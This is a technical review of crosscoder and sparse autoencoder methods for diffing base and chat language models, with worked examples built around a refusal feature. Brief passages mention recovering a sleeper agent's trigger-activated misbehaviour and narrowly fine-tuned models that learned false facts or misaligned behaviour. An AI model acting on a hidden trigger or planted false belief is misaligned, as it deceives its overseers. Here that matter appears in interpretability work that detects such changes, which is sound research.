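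Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the symmetry as incompletely understood and say only that differences in co-activation or context plausibly explain at least part of it. That seems about right. In the co-activation model, changed contexts are enough to produce symmetric lists, but nobody has shown that they produced the lists in Claude.

### Why model-specific latents fire so often

Many of the frequently firing model-specific latents in the smaller Claude models were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Such latents are hard to use in a model diff, because a list of changes helps little if nobody can tell what the changes mean.

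Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for dictionary space, which the refusal example can illustrate with numbers. For each token in each model, a latent that fires at strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9. A shared latent that fires on 10 tokens in both models therefore has a total gain of 18, and a chat-only latent has to fire on 20 tokens to match it.

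This explains why exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones, but not why the gap is so large. The researchers found that exclusive latents fire ten times as often, while this competition would make them fire only about twice as often. Combining several concepts in one latent makes it fire more often still, but doesn't always help the crosscoder. If two equally common concepts have directions at right angles, a latent that points halfway between them fires on twice as many tokens but removes only half the error on each, so the crosscoder gains nothing. Combining concepts helps when their directions overlap. Features for different parts of a chat might well overlap, though the researchers did not test this.

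Their artificial data also complicates the explanation. Even the scarce condition had about one and a half latents for every factor, so each factor could have had its own. Training must have favoured shared factors well before the dictionary ran out of latents.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found more direct evidence of such a preference. They trained three kinds of crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. All three learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

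The preference for shared latents also has a benefit. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference from a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents. Such a crosscoder normally selects latents by their total error reduction across both models, so it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The researchers instead selected the active latents separately for each model. As they expected, this produced more chat-only latents, but no more that were truly specific to the chat model. The additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, so competition with shared latents had apparently been preventing some features from being split.

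### Reserving latents for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose to relieve the competition by setting some latents aside. They reserve a small set $S$ for shared features and force each latent in it to use the same decoder vector $d_i$ in both models. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left( \lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert \right),$$

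with $\lambda_s$ only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the length of a reserved latent's decoder vector once instead of twice, so writing the same thing to both models costs 5–10% of what it would cost an ordinary shared latent.

Because the reserved latents incur so little sparsity penalty, they can fire very often and capture much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less shared structure for the other latents to compete to represent. The researchers reserved 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents.

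The exclusive latents became about as sparse as shared latents are in an ordinary crosscoder, and they were easier to interpret. When a base model was compared with its helpful-only version, most of them now represented a single concept, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The method also recovered the expected changes in a sleeper agent, a model that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger.

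Easing the competition for space changed how often the latents fired, but the exclusive latents were still symmetric. Competition therefore probably isn't what makes the two lists equal.

The implications of this result for the refusal example are less clear. If training gave the refusal feature a reserved latent, the 10 shared tokens would add between 0.1 and 0.2 to the penalty instead of 2. The solution with a shared latent and a chat-only supplement would then have a total penalty of about 2.2 at most, against 4 for the symmetric pair, so the two would no longer tie. If ties of this kind caused the symmetry, we might expect the reserved latents to weaken it, but there may be too few of them to do so. Only 4% of the latents were reserved, and training is most likely to assign them to features that fire almost constantly. A refusal feature fires comparatively rarely, so it would probably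 be assigned ordinary latents.

The remedy needs adjusting for other kinds of comparison. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied it to two small language models that they had trained separately from scratch: a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and an ordinary "dense" model. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect that the lower ratio only suits models as closely related as a base model and its fine-tuned version.

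Their crosscoder found 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the dense one. If symmetry comes from features that one model inherited from the other and then used differently, we would expect unequal numbers here, because neither model inherited anything. But the difference in architecture could also produce unequal numbers by itself. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared latents in the mixture-of-experts model, but less often in the dense model. Competition with shared latents should push both firing rates in the same direction, so it can't be the only influence on how often a latent fires.

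Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the reserved shared latents with a design that reserves latents for the differences between the models. Their dictionary has one section for each model and one for what the two share, and a latent in one model's section cannot write to the other model. On their artificial data, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with reserved shared latents. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. But the design usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to only one model.

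Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking one that turns out to be spurious. It is a worse tradeoff for anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning created a feature or reused one, because assigning a shared concept to only one model makes a reused feature look new. The sections reserved for each model can also hold the two halves of a split feature. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken again found features in one exclusive set that resembled features in the other. They called these "mirror features" and left the cause of the resemblance for future work.

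## Gemma 2 2B: separating new chat features from inherited ones that were misfiled

A latent can be classified as chat-only even though the base model has the same feature. To measure how often this happens in Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat logs. They kept Gemma's chat template, so the training data included its special tokens, whereas the earlier replication on the same two models had marked turns with plain words.

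Their first crosscoder, which they call an L1 crosscoder after the mathematical name for a sum of absolute values, used the original sparsity penalty. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones. A latent counted as chat-only if its chat decoder vector was at least five times as long as its base one, a looser cut-off than the factor of 19 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used. The researchers could make little sense of many of these chat-only latents and suspected that the penalty had created them.

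### Two ways to misfile a feature

The first artefact is Complete Shrinkage. The penalty reduces a latent's base decoder vector to zero, although the base model does represent the concept to some extent. The loss function shows how this can happen. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on a set of tokens, and let $m$ be the average strength of its direction in the base model's activations on those tokens. Leaving out terms that don't depend on it, the length $b$ of the base decoder vector minimises

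$$(m - b)^2 + \lambda b,$$

which gives $b = m - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty takes the same amount off a strong signal and a weak one. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the average strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the chat vector keeps a length of 0.8 and the base vector vanishes.

The average $m$ can be low because the concept is weak in the base model on all of these tokens, or because it is strong on a few of them and absent from the rest. We would expect the second pattern from an inherited feature with many new triggers.

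The second artefact is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other latents, so the chat-only latent needs no base decoder vector. As the worked example for the refusal feature showed, the penalty permits this because it can be exactly as large for a shared latent as for a base-only and a chat-only latent combined.

After Complete Shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, because no latent adds it to the reconstruction, whereas after Latent Decoupling it is in the reconstruction itself.

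### Latent Scaling

To find the concept, the researchers take a chat-only latent's chat decoder vector and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent fires. They call the method Latent Scaling. For latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $y_t$, one per token, they look for the scale $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert \beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^C - y_t \rVert^2 .$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

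$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\,(d_j^C \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d_j^C \rVert^2 \sum_t f_j(t)^2}.$$

If a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, and the latent is either off or on at strength 1, then $\beta$ is that fixed strength times the fraction of the latent's active tokens where the target contains the concept.

The researchers compute $\beta$ once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a latent that only the chat model uses and near 1 for one that both models use equally. The ratio for a new concept may not be exactly 0, because directions in superposition overlap.

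Two further ratios identify the artefact. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses each model's reconstruction as the target, and a high value points to Latent Decoupling. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the error that remains when latent $j$ is removed from the reconstruction, and a high value points to Complete Shrinkage. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2.

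In an invented example, a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 1 and fires at strength 10 on ten tokens. The chat model's activations contain the latent's direction at strength 10 on all ten tokens, so $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 1. The base model's activations contain it at strength 10 on seven tokens and not at all on the other three, so $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.7. The overall ratio of $\beta^{\text{base}}$ to $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is therefore 0.7, and the latent is clearly not specific to the chat model.

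Now suppose a base-only latent writes this direction into the base model's reconstruction on six of the seven tokens, while in the chat model only our latent writes it, without error. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.6, and the error ratio is 0.1 because no latent covers the remaining token. Our latent fails the test because of Latent Decoupling. If no latent had written the direction into the base reconstruction, the ratios would have been 0 and 0.7, and our latent would have failed because of Complete Shrinkage.

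### Why BatchTopK helps

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder without the penalty, using BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times K$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, rather than the $K$ largest on each token as TopK does, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

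In a crosscoder, BatchTopK ranks each activation after multiplying it by the sum of the lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors. The ranking limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize vector length. In the calculation above, the term $\lambda b$ disappears, so the best length is $b = m$. A concept that is weak in the base model gets a short base vector instead of none, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage.

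BatchTopK also discourages Latent Decoupling, because it limits how many latents can be active across a batch, and a split feature uses two of them on every token where both halves fire. This effect is weaker if the dictionary has too few latents, since splitting can still save a latent when the feature fires in each model on some tokens where it doesn't fire in the other.

### How many chat-only latents were misfiled

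Both crosscoders had about 100 latents active per token, but the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, compared with 3,176 in the L1 crosscoder. To compare sets of equal size, Minder and colleagues used all of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm.

Both artefacts were common in the L1 crosscoder, where the chat-only latents' reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents and their error ratios reached about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents showed no such overlap, and their error ratios were close to zero. It also had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, a strict threshold, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder.

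The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents the relative norm assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and what share of those counted as false under Latent Scaling because their ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
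| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no false assignments only because it made no assignments at all, although Latent Scaling did pick out 13 latents with ratios below 0.2 in the medical comparison. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in ten models with narrow fine-tuning, for example on risky financial advice or on documents containing a false fact. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in at most five of the ten. The paper's explanation is that representing a narrow change reduces the reconstruction error very little,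 so latents for what the models share take the available places.

The number of base-only latents also fell, from 1,437 to 5. This undermines the idea, raised in the earlier Gemma replication, that fine-tuning has to delete old representations of assistants, but doesn't refute it, because Minder and colleagues did not examine base-only latents closely. Activations are also larger in the chat model, which moves all relative norms towards the chat end and makes the base-only cut-off harder to reach.

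In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent's relative norm was a good predictor of its Latent Scaling ratios. The absolute correlation was 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by relative norm gave a very different order from ranking them by these ratios.

The 0.87 is weaker evidence than it seems, however. When training without a penalty has converged, each base decoder vector is already the least-squares fit to whatever the other latents leave over. The error ratio then works out as

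$$\nu_j^\varepsilon = \frac{d_j^B \cdot d_j^C}{\lVert d_j^C \rVert^2},$$

which is the ratio of the two vectors' lengths times the cosine between them. A latent whose base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector can't have an error ratio above 0.2. The near-zero error ratios thus confirm that training worked as intended, but they are not independent evidence that the latents are specific to the chat model. The reconstruction ratio is a real check, because it depends on what the other latents write.

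The error ratios also help explain why model-specific latents fire so often. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so many of the most frequently firing latents were misfiled. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation, but its model-specific latents still often fired more than shared ones, so misfiling can't be the whole explanation.

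### Pairs with the same direction

Minder and colleagues also searched the L1 crosscoder for features that had been split into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. They found 109 pairs in which the chat-only latent's chat vector and the base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

They then checked whether the two latents in each pair fire together. They looked for tokens on which one latent exceeded 70% of the pair's highest activation while the other stayed below 30%. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly in different contexts, and in a few pairs they almost never overlapped. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models sometimes encode a concept the same way but use it differently.

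This is some of the most direct evidence so far for an inherited feature with a new context. New triggers alone don't explain the pairs with almost no overlap, because a feature that only gained triggers would still fire in its old contexts. Either these features also lost their old triggers, or another latent now fires on those triggers. However, latents that share a direction may not share a meaning, and the researchers did not report what the pairs represent.

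The pairs can't account for most of the misfiled latents. They involve at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, about 3%, while two-thirds of the chat-only latents failed the ratio test. Most decoupled concepts must therefore be spread over several latents in the base model, or have rotated so far that their cosine similarity is below 0.9.

### Adding chat latents to the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no influence on its behaviour. To measure influence, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and fed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

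$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^C$$

They compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The gap to close is the divergence when $S$ is empty, so that the chat model's later layers receive plain base activations. They tested 512 conversations with answers from the chat model. They reported the first nine answer tokens separately because the models differ most there, with a divergence more than three times as high as over whole answers. They left out the very first token, for reasons explained below.

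Replacing the base version of every latent with its chat version closed 59% of the gap over all tokens and 78% over the first nine tokens. The two crosscoders did almost equally well. They contain about the same information about how the models differ, and the BatchTopK crosscoder is better only at sorting it.

The researchers showed that the BatchTopK crosscoder sorts latents better by splitting each crosscoder's set of 3,176 latents into a more and a less chat-specific half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms did no better than the other, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result, which showed that the L1 crosscoder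 contained influential chat latents that could not be identified by their relative norms.

The 50% comes from all 1,588 latents in the better half, most of which also have a substantial base decoder vector, and not just from the 134 chat-only latents. The test can't distinguish new features from old ones either. If fine-tuning made the base model's refusal direction appear on a user's request, adding that direction to the base activations would close the gap just as well as adding a new one.

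Both crosscoders' latents also missed much of what fine-tuning did. The researchers made another hybrid that kept the base model's reconstruction and took only the reconstruction error, the part the dictionary had failed to explain, from the chat model. Over whole answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) puts both figures at about 60%. They can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear and either part may be enough to cause the same change. Over the first nine tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the latents, so the crosscoders capture how the chat model opens an answer much better than how it continues. Dumas and colleagues got closer to the chat model with SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

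### What the chat-only latents fire on

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret. The researchers read texts on which a latent fired, guessed its meaning, and tested the guess on short prompts of their own. These are some of the results, with the latent's highest activation on each prompt:

| Latent's apparent meaning | Fires on | Fires weakly or not at all on |
|---|---|---|
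| Request for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
| Stereotypes about a group | "I really don't like french people!" (48) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| False statement by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal question to the model | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
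| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |

Other features fired on jokes, on requests for a summary, or depending on how long an answer the user wanted. One fired after the model had refused, even when the refusal made no sense, such as an apology for being unable to say where Paris is.

Several of these latents affect refusals. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese and steered it by adding one latent's direction to the activations on the prompt. With the harmful-instructions latent, the response refused to provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, at five times its maximum activation, the response warned against harmful generalisations about groups of people. Both responses then discussed cheese-making anyway. The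 two latents evidently lead to different reasons for refusing, though the stereotypes latent needed steering far outside its normal range.

An automated test of interpretability supported the researchers' interpretation. A language model described each latent based on texts that activated it, and the test measured how well the description distinguished other activating texts from similar texts that did not activate the latent. L1 latents whose ratios showed the strongest signs of both artefacts scored much lower than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores hardly depended on the ratios.

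About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. The latent that responds to an earlier refusal has 97% of its activity on these tokens. To test how much these positions matter, the researchers built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the real chat model as the hybrid with the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer. They excluded the first answer token from the test because the model predicts it directly from a template token, where the hybrid already uses the chat model's activations and would have matched it almost perfectly.

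Template tokens are also where an inherited feature could most easily gain a new trigger, because the base model's training gave it little need to represent anything in particular there. If the chat model uses these tokens to store a summary of the request, such as "this is harmful", it might reuse the base model's directions for the same idea in ordinary prose. The concentration on template tokens shows where fine-tuning had its effect, but not whether the features there are new.

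### New features or new triggers

Even for latents that pass every test, the base model's reconstruction contains some of the latent's direction on the tokens where it fires. The reconstruction ratio is 0.43 for the personal questions latent and 0.33 for the false statements latent. This may be because the base model has a weaker version of the concept, or only because the directions overlap with others.

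Minder and colleagues found evidence against the simplest kind of reuse, in which an old feature keeps its direction and gains new triggers. If a chat-only latent represented the new triggers, the crosscoder should also have a shared latent with the same direction for the old ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm was below 0.6. This doesn't rule out reuse, because the old feature may have rotated, or the dictionary may lack a latent for it or divide it among several.

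Kassem and colleagues instead took latents that their improved crosscoder had assigned to a narrowly fine-tuned model and used them to steer the model as it was before that fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had learned from false documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the latent's direction. They interpreted similar results for misaligned behaviour as a sign of a capability that was already present but normally inactive. The experiment shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction, but not that the original model ever produces it without steering, as it would have to if the feature were inherited.

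Minder and colleagues don't settle this question, because their crosscoders can't separate new latents from old ones with shifted activation patterns. Each latent has a single activation that both models share. If the refusal feature is active on a harmful request in the chat model only, a shared latent misrepresents one of the models whether it fires or not. The decoder vectors can't correct this, because they are the same on every token and the latent still needs its base vector for the old triggers. The crosscoder therefore has to represent the new triggers with another latent whose base vector is at or near zero, which is also how it represents a concept that the base model never had.

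Latent Scaling doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it examines the base model only on tokens where the latent fires, and the base model's old uses of the direction are mostly or entirely on other tokens. A latent that fires only on the new triggers gets a reconstruction ratio of 0. In the split version of the refusal feature, a base-only latent fires on 10 tokens and a chat-only latent fires on those 10 and 20 more. Even then, the chat-only latent would get a ratio of only 0.33 and pass as chat-specific.

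## Dictionaries built to catch a reused feature

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the ordinary crosscoder, and the invented refusal feature is a convenient test case for them. The feature's direction, here called $r$, is the same in both models. It fires on 10 tokens inside refusals in both, and on 20 more in harmful requests in the chat model only. If training goes well, these latents will represent it:

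| Dictionary | On the 10 old tokens | On the 20 new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the chat model | One latent | The same latent |
| Tied crosscoder | The shared member of a group | The chat member of the same group |
| SAE on the activation difference | None | One latent |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | A shared latent, or one latent from each model's section | A latent from the chat model's section |

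### An SAE trained on the chat model alone

The simplest option is an ordinary SAE that rebuilds only the chat model's activations:

$$\hat{x}^C = c + \sum_i f_i(x^C)\, d_i$$

It learns one latent for $r$, which fires on all 30 tokens. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it will find refusals and requests that ought to be refused, much as you would expect from a refusal feature in an assistant. Two-thirds of the latent's triggers are new, but nothing about the latent suggests this.

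Dumas and colleagues trained such an SAE on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and used Latent Scaling to identify the chat-specific latents. They found many more of these than in their crosscoder. These latents were easy to interpret, and they fired about as often as other latents, unlike a crosscoder's model-specific latents.

But the researchers warn that this design makes it hard to detect latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts. In the invented case, the base model contains the direction on 10 of the latent's 30 tokens, so the Latent Scaling ratio is 0.33, just above one of the cut-offs they used for chat-specific latents (0.3). If the feature had gained 5 new triggers instead of 20, the ratio would be 0.67 and the latent would look shared. The ratio rises with the share of old triggers, so this method is most likely to miss a reused feature that still activates mostly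 on its old triggers.

Dumas and colleagues also tried running a base-model SAE on the chat model, but they could not interpret the latents that looked chat-specific.

### Tied crosscoders

A tied crosscoder arranges its latents in groups of three. Each group has a shared member $f_i^S$, a base member $f_i^B$ and a chat member $f_i^C$, and all three use the same pair of decoder vectors:

$$\hat{x}^B = \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^B)\, d_i^B, \qquad \hat{x}^C = \sum_i (f_i^S + f_i^C)\, d_i^C$$

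The group's strength can therefore differ between the models on the same token. For the refusal feature, the shared member fires on the 10 old tokens, the chat member fires on the 20 new ones, and the base member stays off. A single group then shows both that the feature is old and that it has new triggers.

To break the tie between a shared latent and a split pair, the tied crosscoder multiplies the penalty on base and chat members by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1:

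$$\lambda \sum_i \left[ f_i^S \left( \lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert \right) + \eta \left( f_i^B \lVert d_i^B \rVert + f_i^C \lVert d_i^C \rVert \right) \right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 2$, the solution above has a penalty of 6. Using the base and chat members on the old tokens instead would raise the penalty to 8, so the two solutions no longer tie.

As in an ordinary crosscoder, the encoder can't make the shared member fire at exactly the right strength when the feature's strength varies. But if the shared member fails, the base and chat members can still reconstruct both models' activations correctly. As long as training keeps them in one group, a researcher can see that they belong together, which is not true of the split pairs in an ordinary crosscoder.

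The researcher who proposed the design trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of general text and chat logs. To find features that had changed, he counted how often each member of a group fired. A high ratio of chat firings to shared firings suggests that the feature fires in many contexts only in the chat model. In the invented case, this ratio is 2.

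One group with a ratio of about 0.2 concerned refusals. In chat logs, its chat member fired most strongly when the assistant declined a request, while in general web text, its base member fired on people declining requests or refusing to answer questions. A second group also fired on the assistant's refusals in chat logs, but its base member fired on legal and medical disclaimers in web text. The researcher concluded that the chat model's refusals combine several kinds of refusal from the base model, and more generally that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms.

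Another group of features seemed to mark the end of an exchange between a user and an assistant. The base model's feature fired mostly on the line break before the next "User:", while the chat model's feature fired mostly on a special end-of-text token, which ends a conversation in that model's format. Both features appear to represent the same concept.

An ordinary crosscoder did not produce this kind of explanation. The researcher took interpretable chat-only latents from one and looked up the five base decoder vectors most similar to each, but found nothing he could interpret. He did not try the other obvious baseline, training a separate SAE on each model and matching their decoder vectors.

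These examples are a proof of concept, and they differ from the invented case. A base member writes only to the base model, so it fires where the base model has more of the feature than the shared member supplies. The feature therefore probably became weaker in the chat model on the web-text refusals. If so, it lost some of its old context as well as gaining a new one.

The penalty may also make reuse look more common than it is. The researcher points out that raising $\eta$ encourages the crosscoder to put different concepts into one group. Disclaimers and refusals might be one feature in the base model, or $\eta = 2$ might have grouped two separate features. In every group whose chat member fired, the shared member fired on more tokens, so he found no wholly new chat feature. He suspected that a smaller $\eta$ might reveal some, but he had tried only $\eta = 2$.

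He also tested whether changing which features go together can produce misleading exclusive latents in an ordinary crosscoder. He fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on texts in which the next word was "blue" or "green", but swapped the two words in half of the examples. He trained a second model on the same texts without the swap. A crosscoder trained on these two models learned an exclusive blue-and-green latent for each, and the two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. When he compared the swapped model with the original Gemma, the crosscoder learned a shared blue-and-green latent and an exclusive one for the swapped model, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. These results match the split pair and the shared latent with a supplement, the two solutions that had the same penalty in the refusal example. Both appeared in a real language model after a known change, which makes it more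 plausible that some of the exclusive latents in other comparisons are inherited features too.

In another experiment, the researcher looked for such a change in refusals. Using separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, he listed the latents that were more active on prompts likely to be followed by "I cannot" than on prompts likely to be followed by "Yes". He then listed the latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The latents on both lists made up 19% of all listed latents in the base model and 39% in the chat model, as we would expect if refusal features had begun to fire on harmful requests. But the lists included latents with even tiny differences in activity, and two separately trained SAEs may divide the same concepts differently, so the increase is only suggestive.

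### SAEs trained on the difference

A difference SAE subtracts the base model's activation from the chat model's on the same token and learns a dictionary for the result:

$$\delta = x^C - x^B, \qquad f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot \delta + b_i), \qquad \hat{\delta} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rule that keeps the activations sparse, such as BatchTopK. On the 10 old tokens, the refusal direction $r$ has the same strength in both models, so it cancels out of $\delta$. On the 20 new tokens, $\delta$ contains $r$ at full strength. The dictionary learns a latent that fires only on harmful requests, which separates the new triggers from the old ones.

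Dumas and colleagues tested the difference SAE on Gemma 2 2B with the same hybrid of base and chat model they had used for the crosscoder. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence and its error closed only 30%, whereas the crosscoder's reconstruction and error had each closed about 60%.

The difference SAE also did better when the researchers added only its chat-specific latents. With Latent Scaling cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, these latents closed roughly 40% and 60% of the gap, while the chat-specific latents of the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed about 10–20%. The difference SAE had many more latents below these cut-offs, which could have explained its advantage, so the researchers trained a much smaller version with 2,304 latents and the same limit of about 100 active per token. It still closed 37% and 55% of the gap with its chat-specific latents, and 82%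 with all its latents.

Dictionary size therefore doesn't explain the result, but the test favours the difference SAE. The hybrid needs an accurate $\delta$, which is what a difference SAE learns to rebuild. A crosscoder has to rebuild two full activations that share much of their content, and an error that is small compared with either activation can be large compared with their difference. The 88% shows that a short list of active latents can capture most of what matters for the chat model's predictions, but the test doesn't measure whether those latents correspond to the concepts that fine-tuning changed.

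Subtraction also removes the evidence of reuse. The latent for harmful requests has the direction $r$, but the dictionary doesn't show that $r$ already meant "declining" in the base model. If fine-tuning had created a new direction and placed it on the same 20 tokens, the difference SAE would have learned a latent with the same triggers. Latent Scaling gives a ratio of 0 in both cases.

Other changes are even harder to interpret. If a feature loses a trigger, $\delta$ contains $-r$ on that trigger, and since activations can't be negative, the dictionary needs a second latent that points the opposite way. If the feature rotates from $r$ to $r'$, the latent learns $r' - r$. When the cosine between $r$ and $r'$ is 0.5, the learned direction is 60 degrees from the new direction and 120 degrees from the old one.

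One remedy is to take the directions that changed and look them up in a dictionary for the original model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a version of this for Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on four tasks and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which its activations had moved. They then probed each direction with an SAE trained on the original model to see which of the SAE's latents were affected. In the refusal example, this would match $r$ with the old latent for declining. But this works only if the original dictionary has such a latent, and a principal component can mix several features that changed together.

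Kassem and colleagues instead keep the crosscoder and add the difference to its training loss. They divide the latents into shared ones and a remaining set $N$, and only the latents in $N$ may help to predict the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left( d_i^C - d_i^B \right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Because the dictionary must still reconstruct both models' activations, it can have one latent for the old refusals and another for the new triggers, and a researcher can compare their directions. The extra loss might in principle produce latents that show false differences between the models. To check this, Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of a model. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, almost exactly the value for a latent shared equally by both models.

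### Finding the differences that affect a prediction

Many latents of a difference SAE can be active on one token, and most of them may have little effect on what the chat model writes next. Dumas and colleagues mention that another team, working concurrently, trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and used attribution to find the latents that affect the model's output.

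The team first looks for a token where the two models make very different predictions, as measured by KL divergence. It then asks how much that divergence would fall if the base model had a little more of each latent's direction:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}\big( p_{\text{base}}(x^B + \alpha\, d_i) \,\big\Vert\, p_{\text{chat}} \big) \Big|_{\alpha = 0}$$

The latent with the most negative score has the direction that moves the base model's prediction fastest towards the chat model's. Unlike ordinary attribution, this score does not multiply the gradient by the latent's activation. It measures what adding the direction would do, so a latent can have a strongly negative score on a token where it is barely active.

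In the team's main example, a user asks for a translation of an inappropriate phrase and the chat model refuses. In the refusal, the chat model writes "you" at a point where the base model would write an opening quotation mark with a probability of 99%. The base model went on to translate the phrase in 92% of cases when it continued from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it continued from "you", so this word explains only a small part of the refusal. Adding the direction of the best-scoring latent to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

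The team also used these scores to study what a latent does across many texts. For each latent, they collected the high-divergence tokens where it ranked among the top three, and listed the words that the chat model made more or less likely there. One latent seemed to suppress the word "concerns". To test this, the researchers had a hybrid of the two models complete a friendly offer to help with any questions. It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%, and the hybrid wrote phrases such as "you have" instead. Fine-tuning can evidently add a direction that makes the model less likely to say something, which is easy to miss when looking only for new behaviours.

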